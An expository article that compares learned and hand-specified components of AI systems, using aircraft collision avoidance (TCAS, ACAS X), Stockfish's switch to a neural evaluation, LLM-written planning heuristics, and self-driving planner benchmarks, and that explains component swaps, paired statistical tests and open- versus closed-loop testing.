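# Comparing learned and hand-specified components of AI systems

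## What is compared, and what counts as learned or hand-specified

Engineers can build many parts of an AI system either by writing rules, formulas or program code, or by training, which means letting an algorithm adjust numerical parameters until the part does well on examples or earns a high score. They can use either method for the software that plans a self-driving car's path, the logic that tells an airline pilot to climb away from another aircraft, and the grader that scores a language model's answers during training. To compare the two methods, researchers give one part of each kind the same job and measure which does it better.

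A *component* is a part of a system that has a defined input and output and that engineers can replace without changing the other parts. In a *learned component*, the behaviour is determined mainly by parameters fitted to data or to reward (a numerical score that training is meant to increase). In a *hand-specified component*, people wrote the behaviour down. Inspectors also receive different specifications for the two kinds. In traditional design, each component has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body.

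Developers have to choose because they can often build a component either way. In the typical self-driving architecture that the National Academies describe, engineers could build the trajectory planner by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or by traditional path planning, and the controller by standard methods, learned ones or a mixture. Regulators face the same choice when a new kind of component comes up for approval, as in aircraft collision avoidance. American and European regulators now permit ACAS X, which replaces hand-written rules with an optimised table. Legislation proposed after the January 2025 collision over the Potomac River in Washington would press the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan for the system's wide adoption, as FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reported a year after the accident.

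### The rules of TCAS

The older system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft carry as a last safeguard when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed. It issues traffic advisories, which point out a nearby aircraft (the intruder), and resolution advisories, which instruct the crew how to manoeuvre, always vertically. The component compared here is the threat logic, which takes the estimated positions and speeds of both aircraft and outputs either an advisory or nothing.

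The logic starts by extending both flight paths in straight lines at constant velocity. From these it estimates the time left until the aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau. The FAA's booklet on TCAS II version 7.1, available through the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, gives two formulas:

- range tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots
- vertical tau in seconds = 60 × altitude difference in feet ÷ vertical closing speed in feet per minute

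The logic then compares both values with fixed thresholds that depend on altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, a traffic advisory requires both taus to be below 40 seconds and a resolution advisory requires both to be below 25. For two aircraft closing at 480 knots, 25 seconds corresponds to about 3.3 nautical miles. Longer thresholds protect more airspace but produce more unnecessary alerts.

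Tau alone fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At half a nautical mile and a closing speed of 20 knots, range tau is still 90 seconds, although the aircraft are dangerously close. The designers therefore added a distance threshold, 0.55 nautical miles for resolution advisories in this altitude band, within which the range test passes however slowly the aircraft are closing. A fixed altitude difference serves the same purpose vertically.

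When a resolution advisory is due, the logic chooses between up and down. It simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot's reaction followed by an acceleration of 0.25 g, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation at the closest point. However, if only one direction would take the aircraft through the intruder's altitude, the logic picks the other, provided that it yields the required separation.

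The last step sets the advisory's strength, and the rule is to disturb the flight as little as possible. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with a required separation of 400 feet, in which the logic has already selected a downward direction. The logic simulates four advisories: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, do not climb, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and descend at 2,500 feet per minute. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute is the weakest advisory that achieves 400 feet, so the pilot hears an instruction to descend and sees that rate as the target.

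Beyond these basic steps, other rules govern when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory, how to handle several intruders at once, and when the data on an intruder are too poor to justify any instruction. Engineers added some of these rules after problems in service. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb followed a controller's instruction to descend instead, and the logic of the time did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory. Engineers later wrote a modification for that situation. Such changes are slow because altering any rule or parameter can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that, as Katz and colleagues note, are hard to predict.

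### The table of ACAS X

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) does the same job with a large table that lists the expected cost of each advisory in each situation. The system issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. In the version for airliners, five quantities define a situation: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

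To fill the table, the designers first supply a probabilistic model of what happens next. In it the intruder accelerates at random, following a bell curve centred on zero, and the pilot's reaction time varies instead of always being five seconds. They also supply costs: a large one for a near collision, small ones for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. An algorithm called dynamic programming does the rest. It starts at the moment of potential collision, where the outcome of every situation is known, and works backwards one time step after another with the formula

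$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of giving advisory $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing optimally afterwards, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ follows. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that computing the table takes about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and that the table takes up about 300 megabytes.

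An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of advisory depends on the costs. Let a collision cost 1 and an advisory 0.01, and suppose that one step before the closest point the chance of collision is 5% without an advisory and 2% with a climb. The expected cost is then 0.05 without an advisory and 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 with a climb, so the table selects the climb. If the designers raise the cost of an advisory to 0.04 without changing the model of the world, the expected cost of a climb rises to 0.06 and the table selects no advisory.

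Every second in flight, the system estimates the probability of each situation the aircraft might be in, since its sensors are imperfect. It then averages the table's costs for each advisory, weighted by those probabilities, and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. The designers also add some costs at this stage for requirements that are hard to include in the model, such as a penalty on descending close to the ground.

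The table contains behaviour that nobody wrote down. When the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and some time remains, the choice with the lowest penalty can be to wait until it becomes clear which aircraft will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. It follows from the uncertainty in the model, since an early advisory may point the wrong way and have to be reversed, which carries a high penalty.

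### Middle cases

ACAS X is hard to classify as learned or hand-specified because an optimiser computed the table, but the system's designers chose the costs and the form of the model. Data influenced the table mainly through testing, even where no algorithm fitted an entry directly to a recorded flight. The encounter models, which simulate meetings between aircraft, are statistical distributions fitted to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. During 15 months of tuning, the developers alternated between simulated tests and changes to the logic, some made by hand and some by automated optimisation.

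Sources therefore label ACAS X differently. An exhibition text, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *ACAS X*, describes the family as using "machine learning to optimize traffic alerts", while Katz and colleagues classify the logic as dynamic programming and treat neural networks as a further step that will need new certification processes. The second description is more informative, because a result in favour of ACAS X over TCAS is evidence for optimisation against an explicit model. Extending that result to a neural network trained on examples requires further argument.

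Other components also fall between the two definitions, and it helps to separate what people wrote from what an algorithm produced.

| Component | What people wrote | What an algorithm produced |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS threat logic | Rules and thresholds | Nothing in the rules themselves |
| Hand-written rule with fitted thresholds | The form of the rule | The threshold values |
| ACAS X table | Costs, available advisories, form of the model | The table entries |
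| Neural network that compresses the ACAS X table | The same, plus the network's design | The table entries and the network's parameters |
| Program code from a language model | The request, perhaps some tests | The code |
| Trained model steered by written instructions | The instructions | The parameters that determine how the model applies them |

TCAS would move down one row if an optimiser used recorded encounters to replace the 25-second threshold with the value that best balanced risk and alerts. An engineer could still read the rule and see why it fired. Code written by a language model runs like any other program, and a reviewer can likewise check it line by line, although no person decided on each line. Written instructions to a trained model look like rules and are as quick to edit, but their effect depends on the model's fitted parameters, so a developer has to test the effect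 of each change.

### Three questions behind "better"

People who ask which component is better may want to know which is more accurate, which makes the whole system safer, or which can be shown to be safe before anyone relies on it. They often present evidence on one of these questions as if it settled the others.

Learned components have been much more accurate than hand-specified ones on some tasks. In image recognition, engineers once designed by hand the visual features that a classifier used. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers to find the features themselves, cut the error rate on the ImageNet benchmark from 26% to under 3%, according to the National Academies. These figures measure only how often pictures are mislabelled. The effect of a wrong label on a vehicle depends on the planner, the brakes and how long the error lasts.

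A change to TCAS shows that a less exact output can be safer. In version 7.0, the advisory to reduce vertical speed was "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust". The calculation behind it was sound, but in several encounters pilots increased their vertical speed and flew closer to the intruder. In version 7.1 the designers replaced these advisories with "Level Off, Level Off". According to the FAA booklet on SKYbrary, this requires a larger reduction in vertical speed than the geometry does. The designers accepted that because crews were more likely to respond correctly.

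Features that two components share can matter more than their differences. Neal Suchy, the FAA's TCAS programme manager, told a hearing on the Potomac accident that neither TCAS nor the airliner version of ACAS X would have given the jet's crew a resolution advisory, because both suppress these advisories at low altitude. FlightGlobal reports that a simulation with a prototype of the helicopter version aboard the helicopter produced a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision. That improvement came from equipping the helicopter while leaving the airliner's logic unchanged.

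A written specification helps show that a component is safe, because an inspector can check each rule against the requirement it implements. A set of training examples never covers every possible input, and the National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training tends to improve performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Formal proof is not always feasible and does not yet scale to large networks. Written rules can still be hard to approve. Even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis because its many rules interact.

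### Terms for the tests

A *baseline* is the existing or simpler method that developers compare a new one against. TCAS was the baseline for ACAS X. In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, ACAS X had a lower collision risk and fewer alerts overall than TCAS, but more alerts on approaches to parallel runways.

In an *open-loop test*, the component runs on recorded data and its outputs do not affect what happens next. For collision avoidance, this would mean feeding radar tracks to the logic and noting its advisories while both aircraft keep to their recorded paths. In a *closed-loop test*, the outputs change the situations the component meets afterwards. For example, a simulated pilot follows an advisory, which changes the relative positions of the aircraft, and the logic must then respond to the new positions. The aviation literature also uses "open-loop" to describe how a logic is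 designed, regardless of how it is tested. Katz and colleagues apply the term to TCAS because its rules project a single future and do not allow for later changes of course.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a component was trained or designed for and the conditions in which it is used. The National Academies cite a racing drone whose controller, trained by reinforcement learning, beat a Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat it easily. Distribution shift also affects hand-specified components. The designers of TCAS built in assumptions about traffic density and aircraft performance that suited the 1990s, and as air traffic grew, the same rules produced many nuisance alerts.

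## Exchanging one component while the rest of the system stays fixed

Two complete systems usually differ in several ways at once. When a chess program with a neural network beats one with hand-written rules, the winner may also have a better search or faster code, so the match result alone doesn't show which difference caused the win. In a *component swap*, the experimenter exchanges a single component of one system and leaves the rest unchanged, which rules out most of the other explanations.

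### How a swap works

The experimenter first fixes the interface, meaning the exact form of the component's input and output. Both versions of the component must receive the same information and return the same kind of answer in the same units. The experimenter then holds everything else constant. For collision-avoidance logic, that includes the sensors, the simulated pilot, the computer and the time allowed for each decision.

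Testers then run both versions on the same test cases with the same random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same sequence of chance events, such as sensor errors or delays in the pilot's reaction. In a closed-loop test, the two runs diverge as soon as the components give different outputs. Reusing the seed still helps as long as each source of chance has its own generator. If they all share one, an extra random draw in one run shifts every later event, and the two versions no longer run under the same conditions.

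The last step is a *paired comparison*, in which the experimenter scores both versions on every case and studies the differences. If $A$ and $B$ are the two scores on a case, the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. The measured difference between the components then varies less by chance than if each were tested on separate cases, so the same number of runs can be enough to detect a smaller effect.

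### Why pairing matters

Suppose that components A and B both face the same 1,000 cases, with these invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 950 | 10 |
| A fails | 25 | 15 |

A fails 40 times and B 25 times, which gives failure rates of 4.0% and 2.5%. An unpaired test uses only these two rates, as if the components had faced different cases. The standard error of the difference is about 0.79 percentage points, so the observed difference of 1.5 points is 1.89 standard errors. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the components were equally good, is about 0.06. The difference is therefore not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

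McNemar's test, the standard paired test for results of this kind, ignores the 965 cases in which both components succeed or both fail. If the components were equally good, each of the 35 remaining cases would be as likely to go against A as against B. The test compares the actual split with that expectation:

$$\frac{(25-10)^2}{25+10}=\frac{225}{35}\approx 6.4$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, or 0.017 by an exact calculation, which some statisticians prefer for counts this small. An unpaired test would need about 1,800 cases per component to produce equally strong evidence.

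The paired test's advantage comes entirely from the failures that A and B share. If the components failed independently, with the same totals of 40 and 25, both would fail on only about one case in 1,000, A alone on 39, and B alone on 24. McNemar's test would then give a statistic of 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.06, the same as the unpaired test.

Engineers can also use the paired results to find which cases to examine. B fails less often than A, but it fails in 10 cases where A does not. For a safety component, someone should review those 10 cases before approving the change.

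### Stockfish's evaluation function

Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, provides an unusually clean example of such an exchange. It chooses moves by alpha-beta search, which explores possible continuations and skips those that cannot affect the choice. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each continuation. Until 2020, experts wrote this function by hand, expressing chess concepts as formulas that the developers tuned through test games. The old function therefore belongs with the hand-written rules whose values an algorithm has fitted.

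In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) to the chess program. Contributors had trained it on millions of positions, using evaluations from searches of moderate depth. A typical chess move changes few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, users could switch between the network and the existing evaluation with a single option, and the same search used either one.

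Chess programmers measure differences in strength in Elo points. An advantage of $D$ points corresponds to an expected score of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In a match of 60,000 games, with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, the network version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63.0%, or 92.77 Elo with a 95% margin of error of 2.1. In another 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads instead of one, the advantage was 89.47 ± 2.0.

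Both versions had the same amount of time, but the network version examined fewer positions. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put its speed at more than 50 million positions per second, about half that of the classical version. Equal time is the right condition for someone choosing a chess program, because the network's slowness affects how well the program plays. An experimenter who wanted to know which function judges a single position better would have to equalise the number of positions instead, and the network's advantage would presumably be larger.

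Those two matches had a fixed length, which suits the purpose of measuring a gain. For everyday changes the developers mainly need to decide whether to accept them, and they use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change is worth 0 points ($H_0$) or 2 points ($H_1$). As results come in, it adds up

$$\text{LLR}=\sum \ln\frac{P(\text{result}\mid H_1)}{P(\text{result}\mid H_0)}$$

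A result that is 1% more probable under $H_1$ than under $H_0$ adds about 0.01 to the log-likelihood ratio. If the developers tolerate a 5% risk of each kind of error, they accept the change when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and reject it at −2.94. The test needs relatively few games when a change is clearly good or clearly bad, but it can need very many when the change's true value lies between the two hypotheses.

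The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's bounds as 0 and 2 for improvements at short time controls and 0.5 and 2.5 at long ones. For changes that only have to avoid weakening the program, such as code simplifications, the bounds are −1.75 and 0.25. These values are in normalized Elo, which divides the score difference by the spread of the results. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this scaling makes the expected length of a test independent of the draw rate and the openings played.

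The developers' testing system, Fishtest, also pairs the games. The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours, so each benefits once if the opening favours White. The test uses the combined result of the two games, which has five possible values from 0 to 2 points.

### The removal of the old evaluation

Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation function for almost three years after the developers added the neural network. In August 2020 they limited the function to positions in which one side had much more material, where a quick estimate was good enough. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that this made the program up to 10% faster and raised its rating by 20 Elo.

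By 2023 most of that benefit had gone. The developers played three matches of 100,000 games each between versions with and without the old function, and removing it lowered the rating by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo. They removed it anyway. The build listing *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) dates the change to 11 July 2023. In a message reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they explained that the function made up roughly a quarter of the code and had not led to the hoped-for improvements in the network's inputs or the search.

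In normalized Elo, the three losses were 4.62, 3.72 and 3.95 points. All are much larger than the 1.75-point loss that the wiki lists as the lower bound, so the removal would almost certainly have failed the ordinary test for simplifications. The developers accepted a small measured loss to make the program easier to maintain. In Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written function, a second neural network handles the easily decided positions.

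In the same matches, the margin of error for each match would be about 1.5 Elo if calculated from the wins, draws and losses alone. Using the paired results reduces it to between 0.9 and 1.1, so an unpaired test would have needed two to three times as many games for the same precision. For the two 2020 matches, the same calculation gives a saving of less than 2% from pairing, probably because the openings used then did not favour one colour as strongly.

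A later figure puts the hand-written function about 250 Elo behind the network, according to project documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. However, the developers had stopped working on the hand-written function after adding the network, while they kept improving the network. The 90 Elo gap from 2020 is better evidence about the two methods, because the hand-written function had been tuned for years by then and the network was new.

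### Heuristics for planning

The Stockfish comparison covers one game and two evaluation functions. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested a similar kind of component in eight problem domains, and some of the versions they tested were program code written by language models.

In classical planning, a program receives a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions with known effects, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In the Blocksworld domain, for example, it must rearrange stacks of blocks. The planner searches through possible situations using a heuristic, which estimates how many actions remain. This study used greedy best-first search, which always continues from the situation with the lowest estimate. A poor heuristic can make the search run out of time or memory, but it cannot lead to an invalid plan,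 because the search applies only permitted actions. The researchers therefore counted solved tasks.

The hand-written heuristics in the study are general formulas that work in any domain. The best known, $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$, solves an easier version of the task in which no action undoes anything, and uses the length of that solution as its estimate. The learned heuristic, $h^{\mathrm{WLF}}_{\mathrm{GPR}}$, was trained statistically on example tasks from one domain. Language models wrote the remaining heuristics as Python code, after being given a description of a domain, two example tasks and sample heuristics from other domains. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most of 99 training tasks, breaking ties by speed.

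The test consisted of 90 new tasks in each domain, 720 in total, and most were much larger than the training tasks. The largest Blocksworld task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. Each run had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory.

In one comparison, the researchers changed only the heuristic in Pyperplan, a simple planner written in Python. The planner solved 243 tasks with $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$ and 373 with code from DeepSeek R1, the most successful of five language models. With the smallest model's code, it solved only 214. DeepSeek R1's code helped the planner solve more tasks than $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$ did in six domains and fewer in two, most clearly in Floortile, where the planner solved 4 tasks with DeepSeek R1's code and 10 with $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$.

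The other comparison brings in Fast Downward, a highly optimised planner written in C++. There the hand-written heuristics solved between 294 and 324 tasks and the learned heuristic solved 371. DeepSeek R1's code still ran in Pyperplan, so fewer conditions were equal:

| Condition | Inside Pyperplan | Across the two planners |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks, time and memory | Equal | Equal |
| Search | Same code | Same method, different code |
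| Programming language | Python | C++ against Python |
| Heuristics that used the training tasks | Language models' code | Language models' code and the learned heuristic |

Changing only the planner made a difference of 52 tasks for $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$, which solved 295 in Fast Downward and 243 in Pyperplan. DeepSeek R1's code beat every hand-written heuristic despite running in Pyperplan, the slower planner, which makes that result more convincing. But its lead of two tasks over the learned heuristic does not show which of them is the better component, since that would require running both in the same planner.

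Even within Pyperplan, the heuristics differed in the domain knowledge they used. The language models wrote code for one domain at a time, whereas $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$ is a single formula for all domains. Experts can also write heuristics for a particular domain, although Corrêa and colleagues note that this takes considerable effort, and the test included no expert-written heuristics of that kind. The result of 373 against 243 therefore supports using specialised code over a general formula, but it does not show that language models write better heuristics than experts do.

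The researchers also compared search effort task by task, which helps explain the totals. In Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport, the search examined fewer situations with DeepSeek R1's code than with $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$, so the code's estimates were more informative. In Rovers, the search examined more situations with R1's code but still solved more tasks (32 against 28) because the code was faster to compute. Stockfish gained from the opposite trade-off, since its network is slower than the old function but more accurate.

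### Industrial controllers

In their industrial control benchmark, *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2022, first released in 2021), Song, Lyu and colleagues took nine simulated systems from seven domains, including a chemical reactor, a wind turbine and a rocket landing. They replaced each built-in controller with one trained by reinforcement learning.

The learned controllers did worse than the traditional ones in some comparisons. In several cases they had difficulty with multiple control outputs or failed to balance several requirements. The method favored the learned controllers, because the researchers tried various training algorithms and reward functions for each system and selected the best result, but used only the traditional controller that came with the system. Reinforcement learning has developed since then, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

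### Neighbouring parts tuned to the old component

A swap can put the new component at a disadvantage if engineers tuned the rest of the system to the old one. For example, a chess program may stop searching a continuation when its score falls a certain margin below the best alternative. Developers choose that margin by testing it with the existing evaluation function. If a new function produces more widely spread scores, the same margin cuts off too many continuations and the program loses games, though a small adjustment to the margin would fix this.

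Stockfish's developers attribute version 12's strength to the network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole" in their release notes. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the improvement over Stockfish 11 at about 130 Elo, compared with about 90 from the swap. The extra 40 includes the gain from keeping the old function for unbalanced positions and any other changes between the two versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of retuning alone. It is still a reason not to treat the swap result as the network's full value to the program.

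Today the hand-written function would be at a disadvantage. In Stockfish 18, released in 2026, the search corrects evaluations using patterns it has found in the same search. Putting the 2020 function into that program would mean testing it among parts that the developers had spent years tuning around neural networks.

An experimenter can check whether tuning decided the result by testing each component twice, once with the rest of the system tuned for it and once with the rest tuned for the other component. If the same component performs better under both tunings, the tuning did not decide the result. If each performs better only under its own tuning, comparing the two fully tuned systems is more useful, although that comparison no longer isolates a single component.

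Test tools can also work better on the old component than on its replacement. Song and colleagues used falsification, in which an algorithm searches for inputs that make a system violate a requirement. They found that existing methods, mostly designed for traditional controllers, were not effective enough on learned ones. If such a tool finds few violations in a learned controller, the reason may be a limitation of the tool.

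### Hand-written parts inside learned planners

The result of a swap also depends on where the experimenter draws the component's boundary. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) note in *Mosaic* that most learned planners for self-driving cars use a fixed, often rule-based procedure to select or refine the planned path afterwards. They list scores with and without such additions, on a scale of 0 to 100, for Val14, a set of 1,118 simulated scenarios from the driving benchmark nuPlan. Other road users repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive test and respond to the car in the reactive test.

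| Planner | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner, alone | 89.87 | 82.38 |
| Diffusion Planner, with refinement | 94.26 | 92.90 |
| FlowDrive, alone | 91.21 | 85.37 |
| FlowDrive, hybrid form | 94.81 | 92.96 |
| PDM-Closed, hand-specified | 92.84 | 92.12 |

Both learned planners score below the hand-specified PDM-Closed without additions and above it with them. In the non-reactive test, the additions raise Diffusion Planner's score by 4.39 points and FlowDrive's by 3.60, more than the gap between either planner and PDM-Closed. A study that lists the versions with additions simply as "learned" would attribute these gains to the neural network alone.

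FlowDrive's hybrid form shares a safety rule with PDM-Closed. If either planner predicts a collision within two seconds that would be the car's fault, while the car is moving at less than 5 metres per second, the rule overrides the planned path and brakes at 4.05 metres per second squared. The hybrid form also adds small disturbances while the network generates paths, to make the manoeuvres more varied, so the brake probably accounts for only part of the 3.60 points.

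PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions across the lane, simulates them, scores them with rules and selects the best. To test whether a network proposes better paths than PDM-Closed's rules do, an experimenter should exchange only the step that generates the candidates and use the same simulation, scoring and emergency brake for both. Le Large and colleagues used the same brake for both planners when they combined them. They switched off the separate safety rules and applied one check to the paths from both.

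## How the test environment can decide the winner

Changing only one component rules out most other explanations for a result, but the winner can still depend on the test environment. One rule-based vehicle planner tied for first in a comparison when it drove a simulated car, but came second to last when researchers only checked its planned paths against a human driver's. In a later study, it lost its lead on difficult scenarios when researchers changed how the surrounding cars drove.

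Both results come from nuPlan, the benchmark behind the Val14 planner scores above. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Motional, describes how the benchmark combines a simulator with 1,282 hours of human driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each scenario starts from a recorded situation and lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a map, a route and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and it returns a path for the next few seconds. The recordings are used for an open-loop test and for the two closed-loop tests behind the Val14 scores, one non-reactive and one reactive. In the open-loop test, all road users, including the tested car, repeat their recorded movements, and the score measures how closely the planner's path matches the human driver's. In the non-reactive test,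 the planner controls the tested car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive test, the other vehicles follow a driving rule that lets them brake for the tested car, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The driving rule for the other vehicles is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which traffic researchers published in 2000. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

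$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\bigl[1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\bigr]$$

People choose the acceleration limit $a$, the target speed $v_0$, the safety margin $s^*$ and the exponent $\delta$. The first fraction reduces the acceleration as the car approaches its target speed, and the second reduces it as the gap closes.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target speed of 15, an acceleration limit of 1 metre per second squared, an exponent of 4 and a safety margin of 20 metres. With a gap of 40 metres, the car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. At 20 metres it slows at 0.2, and at 10 metres it brakes at 3.2.

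IDM can also drive the tested car. A search of the map finds a chain of lane centrelines leading towards the destination, and the formula sets the car's speed along it. Researchers use this very simple hand-specified planner as a baseline.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

The closed-loop score of a scenario is a weighted average multiplied by penalties:

$$S=100\times\prod_i m_i\times\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

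| Part of the score | Possible values or weight |
|---|---|
| Penalty $m$: collision that is the car's fault | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Penalty $m$: leaving the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| Penalty $m$: failing to make progress | 0 or 1 |
| Penalty $m$: driving against the traffic | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Average $s$: time to collision | Weight 5 |
| Average $s$: progress along the route | Weight 5 |
| Average $s$: keeping to the speed limit | Weight 4 |
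| Average $s$: comfort | Weight 2 |

A car that gets full marks except for a progress score of 0.8 receives 15/16 of the maximum, or about 94 points. If it also hits another vehicle and is at fault, the scenario scores zero. Over Val14's 1,118 scenarios, one such collision lowers a planner's average by about 0.08 points, so about 12 of them can create a one-point gap between two planners.

The open-loop score combines errors in position and heading over eight seconds, and it drops to zero when the path strays too far from the human driver's. A planner that chooses a different but equally safe lane can therefore score zero in the open-loop test without losing any points in the closed-loop tests.

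### The 2023 comparison

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) measured several planners on all three tests in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Their results on Val14 are now historical, since learned planners have improved a great deal, but they show how strongly the type of test can affect a ranking:

| Planner | Kind | Reactive | Non-reactive | Open-loop |
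|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-specified | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-specified | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 92 | 93 | 84 |

PDM-Open, which had the highest open-loop score, is a small neural network that receives only the centreline of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it cannot brake for other road users. The open-loop score is therefore a poor guide to safe driving.

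When Dauner and colleagues changed only IDM's acceleration limit, from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 but its reactive score fell from 77 to 54.

PDM-Hybrid uses PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and adds a network's corrections only to the later part. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it would with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When the network corrected the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the reactive score fell to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked entries by the average of the three scores.

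### How small errors accumulate

Developers trained the learned planners in this comparison to reproduce what the human driver did next in recorded situations. Human drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. In a closed-loop test, a small error by the planner moves the car to a position slightly unlike those in the recordings. The planner's next output is less reliable there and may move the car even further from them. Dauner and colleagues show a scenario in which PDM-Open follows the same lane as the human driver but gradually leaves the road.

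A worst-case calculation shows how fast this can grow. Suppose a planner makes a wrong move with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar situations and never recovers after its first one. In an open-loop test of $T$ steps, the recording puts the car back in the right place each time, so the expected number of wrong moves is $\varepsilon T$. In a closed-loop test, a wrong move at step $t$ spoils all the remaining steps as well, and the expected number can reach

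$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

A planner that takes ten steps per second for 15 seconds, with an error probability of 0.001 per step, would make an average of 0.15 wrong moves in the open-loop test and up to 11.3 in the closed-loop test. Real planners recover from some errors, so the actual closed-loop number would be lower.

The choice of inputs can raise a planner's open-loop score while lowering its closed-loop score. In a version of PDM-Open without the centreline, adding the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the reactive closed-loop score from 51 to 38. The network had probably learned to continue the motion it was given, which works well when a human drove the recorded motion but repeats the network's own mistakes when it is driving. PlanCNN does not receive the car's own motion, and Dauner and colleagues suggest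 this may be why it had the best closed-loop scores among the learned planners.

Some benchmarks combine features of the two kinds of test. *BLUE* (2026) describes one, NAVSIM, in which the planner supplies a single four-second path and the simulator carries it out while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score depends on outcomes such as collisions and progress. However, the planner makes only one decision, so its errors cannot build up over several.

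### Traffic that follows the same rule

The reactive test may also be biased, because the surrounding vehicles follow IDM, the same model the IDM planner uses. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that these shared assumptions may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed also builds all its candidate paths from IDM.

The non-reactive test is a partial check on whether IDM traffic favors rule-based planners, because none of the other vehicles in it follow IDM. IDM scored 76 there and PDM-Closed 93, almost the same as in the reactive test, and both still beat every learned planner in the 2023 comparison. IDM traffic therefore cannot explain why the rule-based planners won that year.

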